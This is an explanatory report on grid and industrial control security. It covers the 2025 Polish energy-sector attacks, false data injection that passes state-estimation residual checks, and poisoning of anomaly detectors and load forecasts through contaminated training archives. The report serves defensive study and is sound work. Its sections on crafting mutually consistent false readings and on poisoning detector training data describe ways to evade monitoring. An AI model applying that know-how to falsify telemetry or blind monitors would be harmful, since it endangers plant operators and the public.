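On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national incident response team, describes the aim as purely destructive. The attackers damaged equipment at the wind and solar farms, cutting their communication with the grid operator, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked the attackers' attempt to destroy data.

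CERT Polska revealed in August 2026 that the attackers had also hit a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. They stopped a steam turbine and the system that treats water for the process, and operators restored both quickly enough that customers noticed nothing. The plant was undergoing maintenance, and its managers first assumed the contractor's engineers had made a mistake. The managers reported the event for information only. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) explains that investigators looked further because they knew of the other attacks that day.

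Operators reset the affected controllers to factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups. This shortened the outage, which was sensible for a plant that heats homes in winter, but it also erased the controllers' logs. If someone had changed readings as well as stopping the turbine, those logs might have been the only way to find out when the changes began. Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska links the attack to a group often called Berserk Bear, while two security companies, ESET and Dragos, attribute it to a different group, Sandworm.

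In the United States, a second warning followed in August 2026. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), issued with four other agencies, describes attackers who use AI to write scripts aimed at industrial controllers and disguise the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies think the attackers are scouting sites and testing their methods to prepare for later disruption, but do not attribute the activity to anyone. Their main concern is that AI greatly reduces the skill and time needed to write a working script. Brian Proctor, who heads an industrial security company that sells security testing, made much the same point, telling Greig that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time".

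The Polish attacks and the American warning show that outsiders have reached the controllers that collect telemetry at working energy sites, and the scripts described in August can write to a controller's memory as well as read from it. Neither the attacks nor the warning is evidence that anyone has poisoned a model. CERT Polska describes destroyed equipment and lost communications, with no falsified readings, and the American agencies describe preparation.

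### Has anyone poisoned an industrial model?

None of the investigations described here reports a poisoned model, or even a model later trained on the falsified readings. This means little for the older cases, because few industrial sites in 2000 or 2010 had a surrogate that refitted itself to archived data. It means slightly more for the cases of 2025 and 2026, because such models are now common, but the investigators were examining controllers, network traffic and displays, none of which would reveal that a model had learned from bad data.

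Public records of industrial incidents are also patchy. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) found that nobody had published a comprehensive compilation of water-sector incidents. The victims of the 2026 display attacks are anonymous, and Maroochy's utility disclosed its attack under pressure from a prosecution. A company that discovered a corrupted forecasting model would have even less reason to announce it, since it could retrain the model and carry on.

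Proving a poisoning case would also be difficult. Investigators would have to establish that particular records were false, that the model's training window included them, that they changed its predictions, and that somebody had falsified them for that purpose. In the Maroochy case, investigators established that records were false only after months of work and a criminal trial. Proving intent would be harder still. If an intruder altered a water level to mislead operators and a scheduled refit then included it, the model would be contaminated, but this would not count as poisoning because the intruder had not altered the reading to affect the model.

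Deliberate poisoning may really be rare, because the attackers in these cases wanted an immediate effect and had quicker ways to get one. Somebody who can already stop a turbine or disable an alarm gains little by corrupting a forecast and waiting weeks for an operator to act on it. But a model that repeated the false figures on its own would help an attacker who wanted to stay hidden, or an employee who wanted a plant's emissions to look low for years.

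## False data injection in grid state estimation

Grid control rooms catch many false readings through state estimation, which engineers have worked on since about 1970. The software compares meter readings with the values it estimates for the grid. On the day of the 2003 blackout, this comparison revealed a wrong line status in MISO's program, and it can also expose a faulty meter. Researchers have worked out which false readings it cannot expose, and those go into the archive looking like good ones.

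### How an operator infers the state of the grid

Operators need to know the voltage at every bus, a point where lines, generators or customers connect. In an alternating-current grid this means its size and its phase angle, which is how far the voltage cycle at one bus runs ahead of or behind the cycle at a reference bus. Differences in angle drive power along the lines. Most meters record power flows and voltage sizes but not angles, so software has to calculate the angles. In the simplest version, which engineers call the DC model, it treats the relationship as linear:

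$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $z$ is the list of $m$ readings, $x$ holds the $n$ unknown angles and $e$ holds the meter errors. The matrix $H$ describes how each reading depends on the angles, given which lines are in service and their electrical properties. A grid normally has many more readings than unknowns, so no set of angles fits all of them exactly. The estimator picks the angles that fit best, giving more weight to the more accurate meters:

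$$\hat{x} = (H^\top W H)^{-1} H^\top W z$$

The weight of each meter in the diagonal matrix $W$ is $1/\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is the typical size of its error. The software then combines the residuals, $r = z - H\hat{x}$, into one number:

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If the meters have only their normal random errors, $J$ follows a chi-square distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom, so the operator can set a threshold that sound readings would exceed only, say, 1% of the time. When $J$ is too high, the software removes the reading with the largest normalized residual, which is the residual divided by its expected spread, and estimates again until the remaining readings pass (Chu, Pinceti and colleagues, 2021, *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures*). Control centres usually run a nonlinear version of the model, but the logic is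 the same.

### One faulty meter among four

Suppose lines connect three substations, A, B and C, in a triangle, and each line carries 1 MW per unit of angle difference. The unknowns are the angle drops from A to B ($x_1$) and from A to C ($x_2$). Four meters measure the network, each with a typical error of 2 MW. The meter on line A–C is faulty and reads 15 MW too high. We assume the other three are exact to keep the arithmetic short.

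| Meter | Should equal | True value (MW) | Reading (MW) | Estimate (MW) | Residual (MW) | Normalized residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line A–B | $x_1$ | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Line A–C | $x_2$ | 60 | 75 | 65 | +10 | +6.1 |
| Line B–C | $x_2 - x_1$ | 20 | 20 | 25 | −5 | −4.3 |
| Total leaving A | $x_1 + x_2$ | 100 | 100 | 105 | −5 | −4.3 |

The squared residuals add up to 150, so $J = 150/4 = 37.5$. With four readings and two unknowns, the 1% threshold is 9.2, so the alarm goes off. The meter on line A–C has the largest normalized residual, so the software drops it. The other three readings fit $x_1 = 40$ and $x_2 = 60$ exactly, which gives the operator the correct flow on line A–C even though its meter is faulty.

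The check weakens quickly as the number of meters falls. With three readings and two unknowns, a second fault would still raise the alarm, but all three normalized residuals would be the same size, so the software could not identify the faulty meter. With two readings, any values fit perfectly, so there is no check.

### What the test cannot see

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, pointed out that the residual test measures disagreement among readings. If several readings are wrong in ways that agree with one another under the grid model, the residual is the same as it would have been with true readings, however large the errors are. Engineers already knew that related errors could confuse the step that identifies the bad meter, but they had assumed that large errors would still raise the alarm.

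Xiao and Weng (2026) explain in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* why the limit also applies to the nonlinear model. The residual is in effect the distance between the received readings and the nearest set that the laws of power flow allow. False readings that describe a physically possible state of the grid therefore have zero residual and pass at any threshold.

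The result also holds in working software. Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, tested a commercial-grade control-centre package on a simulated network of 27 buses. The software removed a single false reading once it was off by more than about 30 MW. Mutually consistent false readings raised no bad-data alarm until the estimator stopped producing an answer, by which point the error on one line was more than half its normal flow. However, as the errors grew, the program that looks ahead to possible equipment failures went from 2 warnings to 27, which might well have made an operator suspicious.

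### How hard the conditions are to meet

The 2009 paper warned of blackouts over large areas. In its simulations of a 300-bus network, falsifying 10 of the 1,122 meters was usually enough to put a chosen error into one state variable. The longer journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), is more cautious. An attacker would need to know the current layout of the grid, which changes with daily maintenance and unplanned outages. Companies normally keep this information inside their control centres. The attacker would also have to tamper with meters at protected sites or change their readings on the way to the estimator, and experienced operators might notice something odd.

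Later work added further conditions. According to *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (El Mrabet and Ranganathan, 2026), an attacker using the linear model is more likely to trigger the alarm in a real, nonlinear grid. An attacker who knew the operator's estimate of the grid's state could avoid this, but outsiders rarely have it. Teixeira and colleagues remark that anyone with the knowledge and access their tests assumed could probably do worse damage by other means.

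The consequences of false data injection may also be limited. In *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated a synthetic Texas grid of 2,000 buses, operated, as large grids are, to survive the loss of any one line. Although they assumed an adversary with complete knowledge of the operator's software, false data never overloaded a line in normal operation. Overloads appeared only if a particular second line also failed, and then on 8 of the 25 lines and transformers they examined. Most overloads were under 10%, which leaves operators time to respond. One case would have required control of measurements at more than 800 buses. However, nothing in the simulated grid ran above 90% of its rating beforehand, and a more heavily loaded grid might do worse.

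For large transmission grids, a blackout caused by false data alone seems unlikely, and none of the recorded incidents involved this method. The argument about secret grid layouts has weakened, however. Xiao and Weng show that an attacker can exploit the blind spot without detailed knowledge of the network, because past measurements reflect its structure. They add that outside analytics platforms increasingly process such data. Utilities therefore have reason to control who can read the historian as well as who can change it.

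Local distribution grids are also less well protected than transmission grids, because they have few meters. Their estimators fill the gaps with pseudo-measurements, such as load forecasts. In the triangle example, two thirds of the faulty meter's error showed up in its own residual. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, calculated this share for a simulated feeder with 26 solar installations and found a median of 1% for the solar units' power readings. Nearly all of an error in a typical solar reading therefore goes into the estimate.

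### Protecting meters and adding independent ones

The most direct defence is to make some readings very hard to falsify, through encryption, physical security or both. If the protected meters are enough to determine every angle, any large error in the estimated angles must contradict at least one protected reading. In the triangle, protecting any two of the four meters would be enough. The 300-bus network has 299 unknown angles in the linear model, so full protection would take at least 299 of its 1,122 meters, or about 27%. That would be expensive but not unreasonable, particularly since, as Teixeira and colleagues note, one device usually gathers all the readings in a substation, and securing it protects them all. Chu and colleagues (2020) suggest starting with the measurements around the most vulnerable lines.

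Extra unprotected meters help less. Teixeira and colleagues found that adding them raised the number of readings an attacker would have to falsify together, but did not guarantee protection for any measurement that lacked it before. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) attributes many weaknesses to older meter layouts designed with little thought for coordinated falsification, and suggests that planning new layouts around the network's structure could improve resistance at fairly low cost.

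A phasor measurement unit measures the phase angle directly and timestamps each reading using GPS, so readings from distant places can be compared. North America has more than 2,500 of them, each producing 30 to 60 samples a second, according to El Mrabet and Ranganathan. A secured unit guarantees the angles at its own bus and the neighbouring ones, according to *Preventing Outages under Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attack with Secured PMUs* (2022), so one unit at substation A would cover the whole triangle. The units' clocks are vulnerable, however. El Mrabet and Ranganathan cite an experiment in which false GPS signals shifted a unit's timing beyond the limit in the industry standard. Units that take their time from the same signal are not fully independent of one another.

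Xia's feeder gives the clearest recent evidence on independent readings. A safety check decided whether groups of solar units could export more power without pushing the voltage over its limit. When the solar telemetry was false, a check that relied on the estimator and its residual test approved 95% of the unsafe requests, while one that also used customers' smart-meter readings, which reach the operator by a separate route, approved 3.1%. The second check also rejected 22% of the safe requests, though all of these were within 1% of the limit, and ordinary requests would cause fewer refusals.

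How the operator used the independent readings mattered as much as having them. Xia also fed the same smart-meter readings into the estimator as extra measurements and compared this with the separate check at equal rates of false refusal. The estimator approved 32% of unsafe requests, and the separate check approved 8%. When the false data was tailored to each approach, these rates rose to 78% and 20%.

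In moving target defence, the operator slightly alters the electrical properties of some lines, using devices already installed on them, so that false readings consistent with the old grid model may be inconsistent with the new one. These changes make the grid more costly to run, and *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) notes that most methods are predictable because they choose a single fixed plan for each operating condition. A cheaper approach is to combine the current readings with a trusted prior estimate. In *Cyber-Resilient System Identification for Power Grid through Bayesian Integration* (2025), this cut the estimation error under targeted false data by over 70% and took less than a minute per time step on a laptop for a network of 2,383 buses. The method depends on a sound prior, and the obvious source for one is archived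 telemetry.

### Learned detectors and a test for readings that fit too well

Many researchers have responded by training detectors on examples of false data. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, tested five such detectors on a 14-bus network. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of false readings caught, and runs from 0 to 1. Four of the five detectors scored at least 0.989 on the classic kind of false data and 0 on a newer kind generated by neural networks. Retraining on the newer kind raised one detector's score to 0.750, but it fell back to 0 when the operator switched lines in or out. Because operators often reconfigure their grids, a high score on one fixed layout is weak evidence of performance in service.

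The proposed method returns to $J$, which the ordinary test flags only when it is too high. On the 14-bus network, $J$ was normally around 41 but about 8 for the false data, because the generated readings lacked the noise of real meters. A rule that also flags very low values kept its average F1 above 0.98 on four networks, even after reconfiguration and without retraining.

This elegant result depends on how real meters behave. When Liu, Wu and Liu made the noise in neighbouring meters correlated, the score for a version of the rule that learns its limits from normal data fell to about 0.64. If half of the test cases were false, as in their main comparison, an alarm that went off every time would score 0.67. Real meters can share errors, for example when technicians calibrate them against the same equipment, as may have happened at Sizewell. The rule also works only while false readings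 remain smoother than real ones.

### What a surrogate learns from readings that pass

Although the residual test was not designed to filter training data, in practice it comes close to doing so, because engineers know to leave out the readings it rejects. Readings that pass go into the historian with nothing to mark them as suspect. If those readings are false but consistent with one another, a surrogate trained on them learns grid states that never occurred.

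In the 14-bus simulations, false readings that passed the ordinary test made the estimated flow on the worst-affected line wrong by a median of 4.9 MW, about 16%, compared with 0.3 MW in normal operation. In the synthetic Texas grid, false data rarely overloaded a line, but this does not show that training data are safe, because a training record can be wrong without any line being overloaded.

Chu and colleagues (2021) explain that, with generation fixed, false data of this kind make load appear to move between buses while the total stays the same. A forecast of a whole system's load, like Dominion Energy's, would probably change little, but forecasts for single substations, like Alliander's, would learn the wrong load at each affected place. Local grids are also where estimators rely most on load forecasts as pseudo-measurements. A forecast from a model trained on false records could therefore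 become one of the values used to check later readings, although estimators give such forecasts little weight.

Poisoned archives can also weaken detectors. Chu and colleagues (2021) built one that compares each new set of loads with the most similar set in the archive and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. It caught almost every falsification that would have seriously overloaded a line. But the archived loads are "assumed to be attack free", and if the archive already contains consistent false readings, similar new ones will look normal.

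The residual test can also miss errors that no attacker introduced. Xia found that it caught gross mistakes in the operator's records, such as a wrong switch position, but missed smaller ones, such as one customer connection listed on the wrong phase. Such mistakes can stay in the records for years and affect every estimate made in that time. An operator who archives the network model and the value of $J$ alongside the readings can at least retest old data when somebody corrects the records or finds a better test.

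## Contaminated training data in models of normal plant operation

Chu and colleagues assumed that the archive behind their load detector contained no attacks. Almost every industrial anomaly detector depends on the same assumption, because it learns normal operation from old telemetry. Such a detector is also a surrogate, in that it models a healthy plant for software to compare with the real one. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, call the assumption unrealistic in most applications, since a large archive may already contain the early stages of an unnoticed intrusion.

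### How a detector learns normal operation

Plants have plenty of records of normal operation and few of attacks, so engineers usually fit a detector to normal records alone. One widely used design is the autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes each record through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. As with any surrogate, engineers fit its parameters $\Theta$ by minimizing a total error, here the error in rebuilding the records:

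$$L(\Theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the set of readings at one moment and $\hat{x}_i$ is the network's rebuilt version. The middle layer is too narrow to copy every reading separately, so the network has to learn how the readings move together, for example that a tank's level falls when its outlet pump runs. If a record breaks those relationships, the network rebuilds it badly, and the size of the error becomes the record's anomaly score. The engineer then chooses a threshold for the alarm. *PhaseNet++* (2026), which describes a detector for a water plant, sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on validation data, so about one ordinary record in a hundred would trigger the alarm.

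An autoencoder is trained to reduce its total reconstruction error over every record in the archive. If the archive includes an unlabelled fault, the network learns to rebuild that too, and then gives similar faults a low score. In *CLEANet*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025) found unlabelled faults in the training half of a public dataset from eBay's servers. Some were obvious jumps, but others stayed close to the normal pattern. A missed fault does not prove that the training data were contaminated, however. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) warns that these networks can also rebuild anomalies absent from the training data.

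### What a few false records do

Suppose a detector monitors the level in one tank and raises an alarm when a reading is more than four standard deviations from the average. Its training data contain 1,000 normal levels, with an average of 650 mm and a standard deviation of 50 mm, and ten unlabelled readings of 950 mm from a stuck valve. Without the fault records, the upper limit would be 850 mm. Including them raises the average to 653 mm, the standard deviation to 58 mm and the limit to about 885 mm. The detector is less sensitive, but it would still catch the same fault if the valve stuck again.

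A detector that measures the distance to the closest training record behaves very differently. If it raises an alarm at distances over 20 mm, it would have flagged a level of 950 mm immediately without the false records. After training on them, it accepts every level from 930 to 970 mm, and a single false record at 950 mm would have had the same effect. Contamination of this kind makes both detectors raise fewer alarms, so neither gives operators any sign of trouble.

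Contamination is common even in benchmark data for detectors. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) reports that 122 of 259 series in a widely used Yahoo collection have anomalies in the training portion. *IMPACT* (2026) reports an experiment that moved some known anomalies into the training data, at rates from 2% to 10%. Detectors that treated all unlabelled data as normal got steadily worse as the rate rose, and they tended to miss anomalies similar to those added.

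### Eleven detectors and one water plant

In the fullest comparison on industrial data, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026), Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues tested 11 detectors on records from Secure Water Treatment, a six-stage testbed in Singapore that doses, filters and purifies real water. The testbed's operators ran it normally for seven days, then launched 36 attacks on it over the next four. Ozbek and colleagues used 449,919 records, each with 44 readings, and 12.14% of the records came from attacks.

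The study set aside 15% of the records for choosing each detector's threshold and 15% for the final test. It fitted most of the detectors to the roughly 277,000 normal records in the remaining 70%, then contaminated this training pool in three ways. The first added randomly chosen attack records, labelled as normal. The second added only attack records that resembled average operation. The third added no records but put small, bounded random errors into some of the normal ones. False records made up 1% to 10% of the pool. For a plant with a 90-day training window, that would be between 22 hours and nine days of bad data.

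As with the grid detectors, the main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision ($P$) and recall ($R$). If $TP$ is the number of attack records caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of attack records missed, then:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The false-negative rate is the share of attack records missed, $FN/(TP+FN)$, or $1-R$. A detector that raised an alarm on every record in this test would catch every attack, but only 12.14% of its alarms would be right, giving an F1 of about 0.22. An F1 near 0.22 is therefore no evidence that a detector can tell attacks from normal operation.

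| Detector | How it represents normal operation | F1, clean data | Attack records missed, clean data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | Rebuilds sequences of 30 records | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Compares how crowded a record's surroundings are with those of its neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Looks at the angles from a record to its neighbours | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
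| Autoencoder | Rebuilds one record at a time | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Measures the distance to the fifth-closest record | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | Draws a smooth boundary around most records | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Fits a flat surface through the data | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histogram detector | Counts how common each reading is, sensor by sensor | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
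| Cluster-based detector | Measures the distance to large groups of records | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Counts the random cuts needed to separate a record from the rest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance | Measures the distance from a centre fitted without the most extreme records | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

Some of the detectors that scored best on clean data scored worst on contaminated data. With random attack records at the 1% level, the recurrent autoencoder fell from 0.881 to about 0.440, the angle-based detector from 0.874 to about 0.305, and nearest neighbours from 0.848 to about 0.335. In their worst tests, local outlier factor, nearest neighbours and the angle-based detector scored between 0.20 and 0.22, no better than an alarm that is always on. The scores of four simpler models, PCA, the support vector machine, the histogram detector and isolation forest,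 never fell by more than 0.068.

### Why some models barely changed

The three detectors whose performance collapsed compare each record with between five and twenty of its neighbours in the training data. Good records elsewhere therefore do not dilute a false record's effect on similar records, just as one stray level was enough to open a gap in the tank example. Ozbek and colleagues fitted these three detectors to a sample of 50,000 records to save computing time. At 1% contamination, the sample probably held about 500 attack records, enough to give many later attacks apparently normal neighbours.

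The four stable models summarise the whole training set, so a small group of attack records has little influence on them. PCA keeps the directions in which the readings vary most, and a few attack records rarely add enough variation to change those directions. The histogram detector sorts each sensor's values into ten bins, whose counts hardly change when 1% of the records are attack records. Isolation forest builds each of its 100 trees from only 256 records. At the 1% level, two or three of these would be attack records, so they stay rare and easy to separate.

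The autoencoders fall in between. Every record contributes to their training error, so the ordinary autoencoder deteriorated gradually, to about 0.566 with random attack records at the 10% level. The recurrent version lost half its score at 1%, but it coped much better with false records chosen to resemble average operation. This probably reflects a weakness in the test rather than a strength of the model, because Ozbek and colleagues chose those records one at a time by their similarity to an average state, whereas the recurrent model reads sequences.

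Simple models can be unstable when their training data is contaminated. Nearest neighbours, among the simplest methods in the table, is one example. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) also found that contamination hurt some classic models more than advanced ones in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*. The robust covariance detector discards extreme training records before it fits, but it still lost 0.126, more than plain PCA.

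Ozbek and colleagues found that small random errors in normal records made little difference to any of the 11 detectors. Random errors fall both above and below the true value, so they largely cancel when a model learns from thousands of records. The result does not extend to a drifting meter, which shifts every reading the same way. Ozbek and colleagues caution that they did not test errors that were biased, persistent or coordinated between sensors.

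### How far the results apply

These results come from one testbed, and parts of the design probably exaggerate the effect contamination would have in a working plant. The false records came from the same 36 attacks as the test records. At the 1% level there were about 2,800 false records, an average of 77 per attack, so a neighbour-based detector's training data often included a record from almost the same moment as the one being tested. At a real plant, a later attack might look nothing like the one hidden in the archive, which would make it easier to detect.

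The data treated as clean may also have been contaminated. Ozbek and colleagues describe their records as a pool from the normal and attack periods, but Zhang and colleagues list exactly 449,919 records for the standard test file, which covers only the attack period. If these are the same records, most detectors learned normal operation from the gaps between attacks, when the plant may still have been recovering.

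Other parts of the design make contamination look milder than it might be. Ozbek and colleagues reset every threshold using clean validation data with the attacks correctly labelled, and few plants have such data. A plant that used the 99th-percentile rule on a contaminated archive could also set its threshold too high. If 2% of the validation records were unlabelled attacks with the highest scores, the threshold would fall in the middle of them, and about half of similar attacks would go undetected even if the model itself were sound.

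The contamination also went no higher than 10%, whereas staff who tamper with a monitor for years, as at Berkshire Power, can falsify its readings for the whole training window.

The tuning was also uneven. Ozbek and colleagues tried 426 configurations of the ordinary autoencoder and 216 of the recurrent one, and chose the winners partly by how well they withstood contamination. They left seven of the nine classical detectors at or near their default settings. The autoencoders' losses would therefore probably be larger without this tuning, and better settings might have reduced the losses of the neighbour-based models.

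Nobody in the study was trying to defeat a particular model, and Ozbek and colleagues point to earlier research in which deliberate poisoning did distort PCA detectors. So their own results are good evidence that PCA tolerates careless labelling, but weak evidence that it would resist a capable adversary.

### Accuracy against stability

The stable models score lower on clean data, mainly because they miss more attacks. By back-calculation from the published averages, about 98% of the alarms from PCA and from isolation forest were correct, roughly the same as for the recurrent autoencoder. But PCA missed 31% of attack records and isolation forest missed 42%, compared with 20% for either autoencoder. An operator who chooses PCA accepts a permanently lower detection rate in return for protection against contamination that may never happen.

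The choice between the ordinary autoencoder and PCA depends on how likely the archive is to be contaminated. On clean data the autoencoder's F1 is 0.054 higher, but in each model's worst contamination test the autoencoder loses 0.302 and PCA loses 0.045. If an archive is either clean or as badly contaminated as in those tests, the autoencoder has the higher expected F1 only when the chance of contamination is below about 21%. An operator with well-kept change logs and calibration records might reasonably put the chance lower than that, but one who has just taken over a plant with no maintenance history probably should not. This rough calculation weighs missed attacks and false alarms as F1 does, and operators of a plant where a missed attack could injure people would want to weigh them differently.

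The complex models' advantage on clean data is uncertain, because scores depend heavily on how researchers run the test. On data from the same water testbed, PCA's F1 score was 0.833 in *Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 0.753 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and 0.261 in *CAAD* (2026), whose own model scored 0.952. These differences are much larger than the gap between PCA and the autoencoders in Ozbek and colleagues' table. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) avoids choosing a threshold by measuring how often a detector ranks an attack record above a normal one. PCA did so 92.1% of the time and an autoencoder 91.7%.

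PCA is therefore a sensible starting point for a plant that cannot verify that its archived data is clean. It also trains quickly, taking 1.5 seconds in Ozbek and colleagues' tests against about two minutes for the ordinary autoencoder, so a plant could run both. If PCA flagged records that the autoencoder classified as normal, that would be a reason to inspect the training data. Ozbek and colleagues did not test this pairing, and it would fail if the same false records had distorted both models.

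Cleaning the data first would reduce the need to choose. Masakuna and colleagues' cleaning method raised F1 by 11.2% on average across several models and datasets, but it discarded some good records and did not work when contamination was heavy. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) instead describes a way to adjust the output of a detector already trained on contaminated data.

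### Detectors that keep retraining

Ozbek and colleagues fitted each detector once, to a fixed archive. Many detectors in service refit themselves to new readings as the plant changes. This can build a faulty meter's error into the model and might also let in deliberately falsified readings. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, the first study of poisoning in continuously retrained autoencoders, found that a detector trained on the Singapore testbed's data withstood poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. They suggested that such detectors might be more robust than those for malware or images.

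That conclusion was too optimistic. A year later, in *Poisoning attacks on cyber attack detectors for industrial control systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) reported that poisoning could succeed on real testbed data. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) extended the work to a simulated chemical plant and stressed how difficult it is to poison a process that a control system is actively regulating.

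These studies conflict less with Ozbek and colleagues' than they appear to, because the contamination enters by different routes. The Kravchik studies concern false signals that reach a detector while the plant is running, whereas Ozbek and colleagues placed attack records directly into the training pool, as a labelling mistake or a bad export from the historian might. Records that enter this way never have to pass as live readings, so archives and labels need their own protection, even at a plant whose live detector has performed well.

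Later research has extended the concern beyond autoencoders. In *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems*, a survey of 101 studies, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe successful poisoning experiments on several other kinds of industrial model, including models that multiple sites train together without sharing their raw data. They also warn that an adversary could exploit the routine updates operators make to keep up with drift.

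## Poisoned data in forecasting, control and chip-making models

An anomaly detector trained on false records usually fails by not raising an alarm. A faulty forecasting, control or virtual metrology model can do more direct harm, because people or machines act on the numbers it produces. How much harm it does depends largely on how soon someone checks those numbers against real measurements.

### Electricity forecasts and the decisions that follow

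A load forecasting model learns how demand varies with the time, the season and the weather. Researchers often compare new methods with a standard regression model that has 289 variables. These cover the hour, the day of the week, the month, the temperature and combinations of these. *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same variables.

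The model estimates a separate effect for each month, so an error in one part of the archive can stay hidden for most of the year. Suppose the training window contains two Januaries, and a faulty meter read 10% low throughout one of them. The January forecasts would be roughly 5% low, but the July forecasts would hardly change, so a test in July would not reveal the problem.

Grid operators use forecasts to decide which power stations to start and how much each should produce (Chen and Tan, 2019, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*). If the forecasts are too high, companies pay for generation they do not need and may eventually build unneeded capacity. If they are too low for years, companies build too little, which Luo and colleagues warn could cause brownouts or even blackouts.

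The more likely loss for a whole grid is money. On a day with 10,000 MW of demand, a forecast 3% too high would lead operators to schedule 300 MW too much, nearly the output of two turbines like Great River Energy's. Generation has to match demand at every moment, so operators would notice the surplus and cut output. A single substation has no such automatic check. If Alliander's forecast for a substation were too low, staff might not call on customers with flexible contracts, and a cable could overload.

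### Experiments with falsified load histories

In *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, Hong (2017) summarises an early experiment with Jian Luo and Shu-Cherng Fang. They altered randomly chosen values in a public load history, fitted four kinds of model to it and forecast demand a year ahead. Support vector regression, which ignores errors smaller than a set tolerance, was the most robust, closely followed by ordinary linear regression. A neural network did worse, and a method based on fuzzy logic did worst. None of the four gave satisfactory forecasts when the falsification was extensive.

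*Robustness of Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting against False Data Injection Attacks* compares six wind forecasting models, none of which remained accurate when the false data were severe.

Forecasters have since tried model-fitting methods that give unusual records less influence. One is median regression, which minimizes absolute rather than squared errors, so a single huge error counts for less. According to Luo and colleagues, earlier methods of this type could not produce accurate forecasts once more than 40% of the data was falsified.

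A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a faulty meter reads too high in 30% of hours, scattered at random, and the model's ordinary forecasting errors are normally distributed and average 4%. The bias in the forecasts would be about:

| Fault in the affected hours | Bias with least squares | Bias with median regression |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 10% too high | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Reads 50% too high | 15.0% | 2.8% |

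Median regression limits the damage from gross errors but does little about moderate ones, which look much like ordinary variation in demand. If the share of faulty readings rose to 40%, the bias from a gross fault would reach nearly 5% even with median regression. If more than half the readings were false, the median would be a false reading.

Luo and colleagues add a weight for each record. They first fit a median regression and calculate the size of each record's residual, $\gamma_i$. If $\tilde\gamma$ is the median of these sizes and $M$ is the median distance from it, the weight is

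$$\beta_i = e^{-|\gamma_i - \tilde\gamma|/M}$$

A record with an unusually large residual gets a weight near zero and has little effect on the final model. Good records lose influence too, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. By the definition of $M$, about half of all records get a weight below 0.37, even if none is false. Their model was more accurate than four competitors in experiments that falsified as much as a majority of the load history, but this does not show that its forecasts were accurate enough to run a grid.

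Robust fitting does not necessarily make forecasts worse when the data are sound. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) describes a different robust method, trained on hourly data from New England for 2013 and 2014 and tested on 2015. Its average error across ten datasets was about 4%, nearly the same as ordinary regression's. The paper is an unfinished draft, so its results on falsified data need confirmation. Still, a utility would risk little by running a robust model alongside its ordinary one and investigating when their forecasts differ.

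These experiments scatter false values at random through the historical data. A real fault often lasts for weeks, and an employee who falsifies readings may do so every day. Scattered errors are easier to find, because a value that jumps for one hour stands out from the readings around it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that models tolerate some careless record-keeping, but weaker evidence about long, consistent falsification like that at Berkshire Power.

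### What experiments on finished forecasts add

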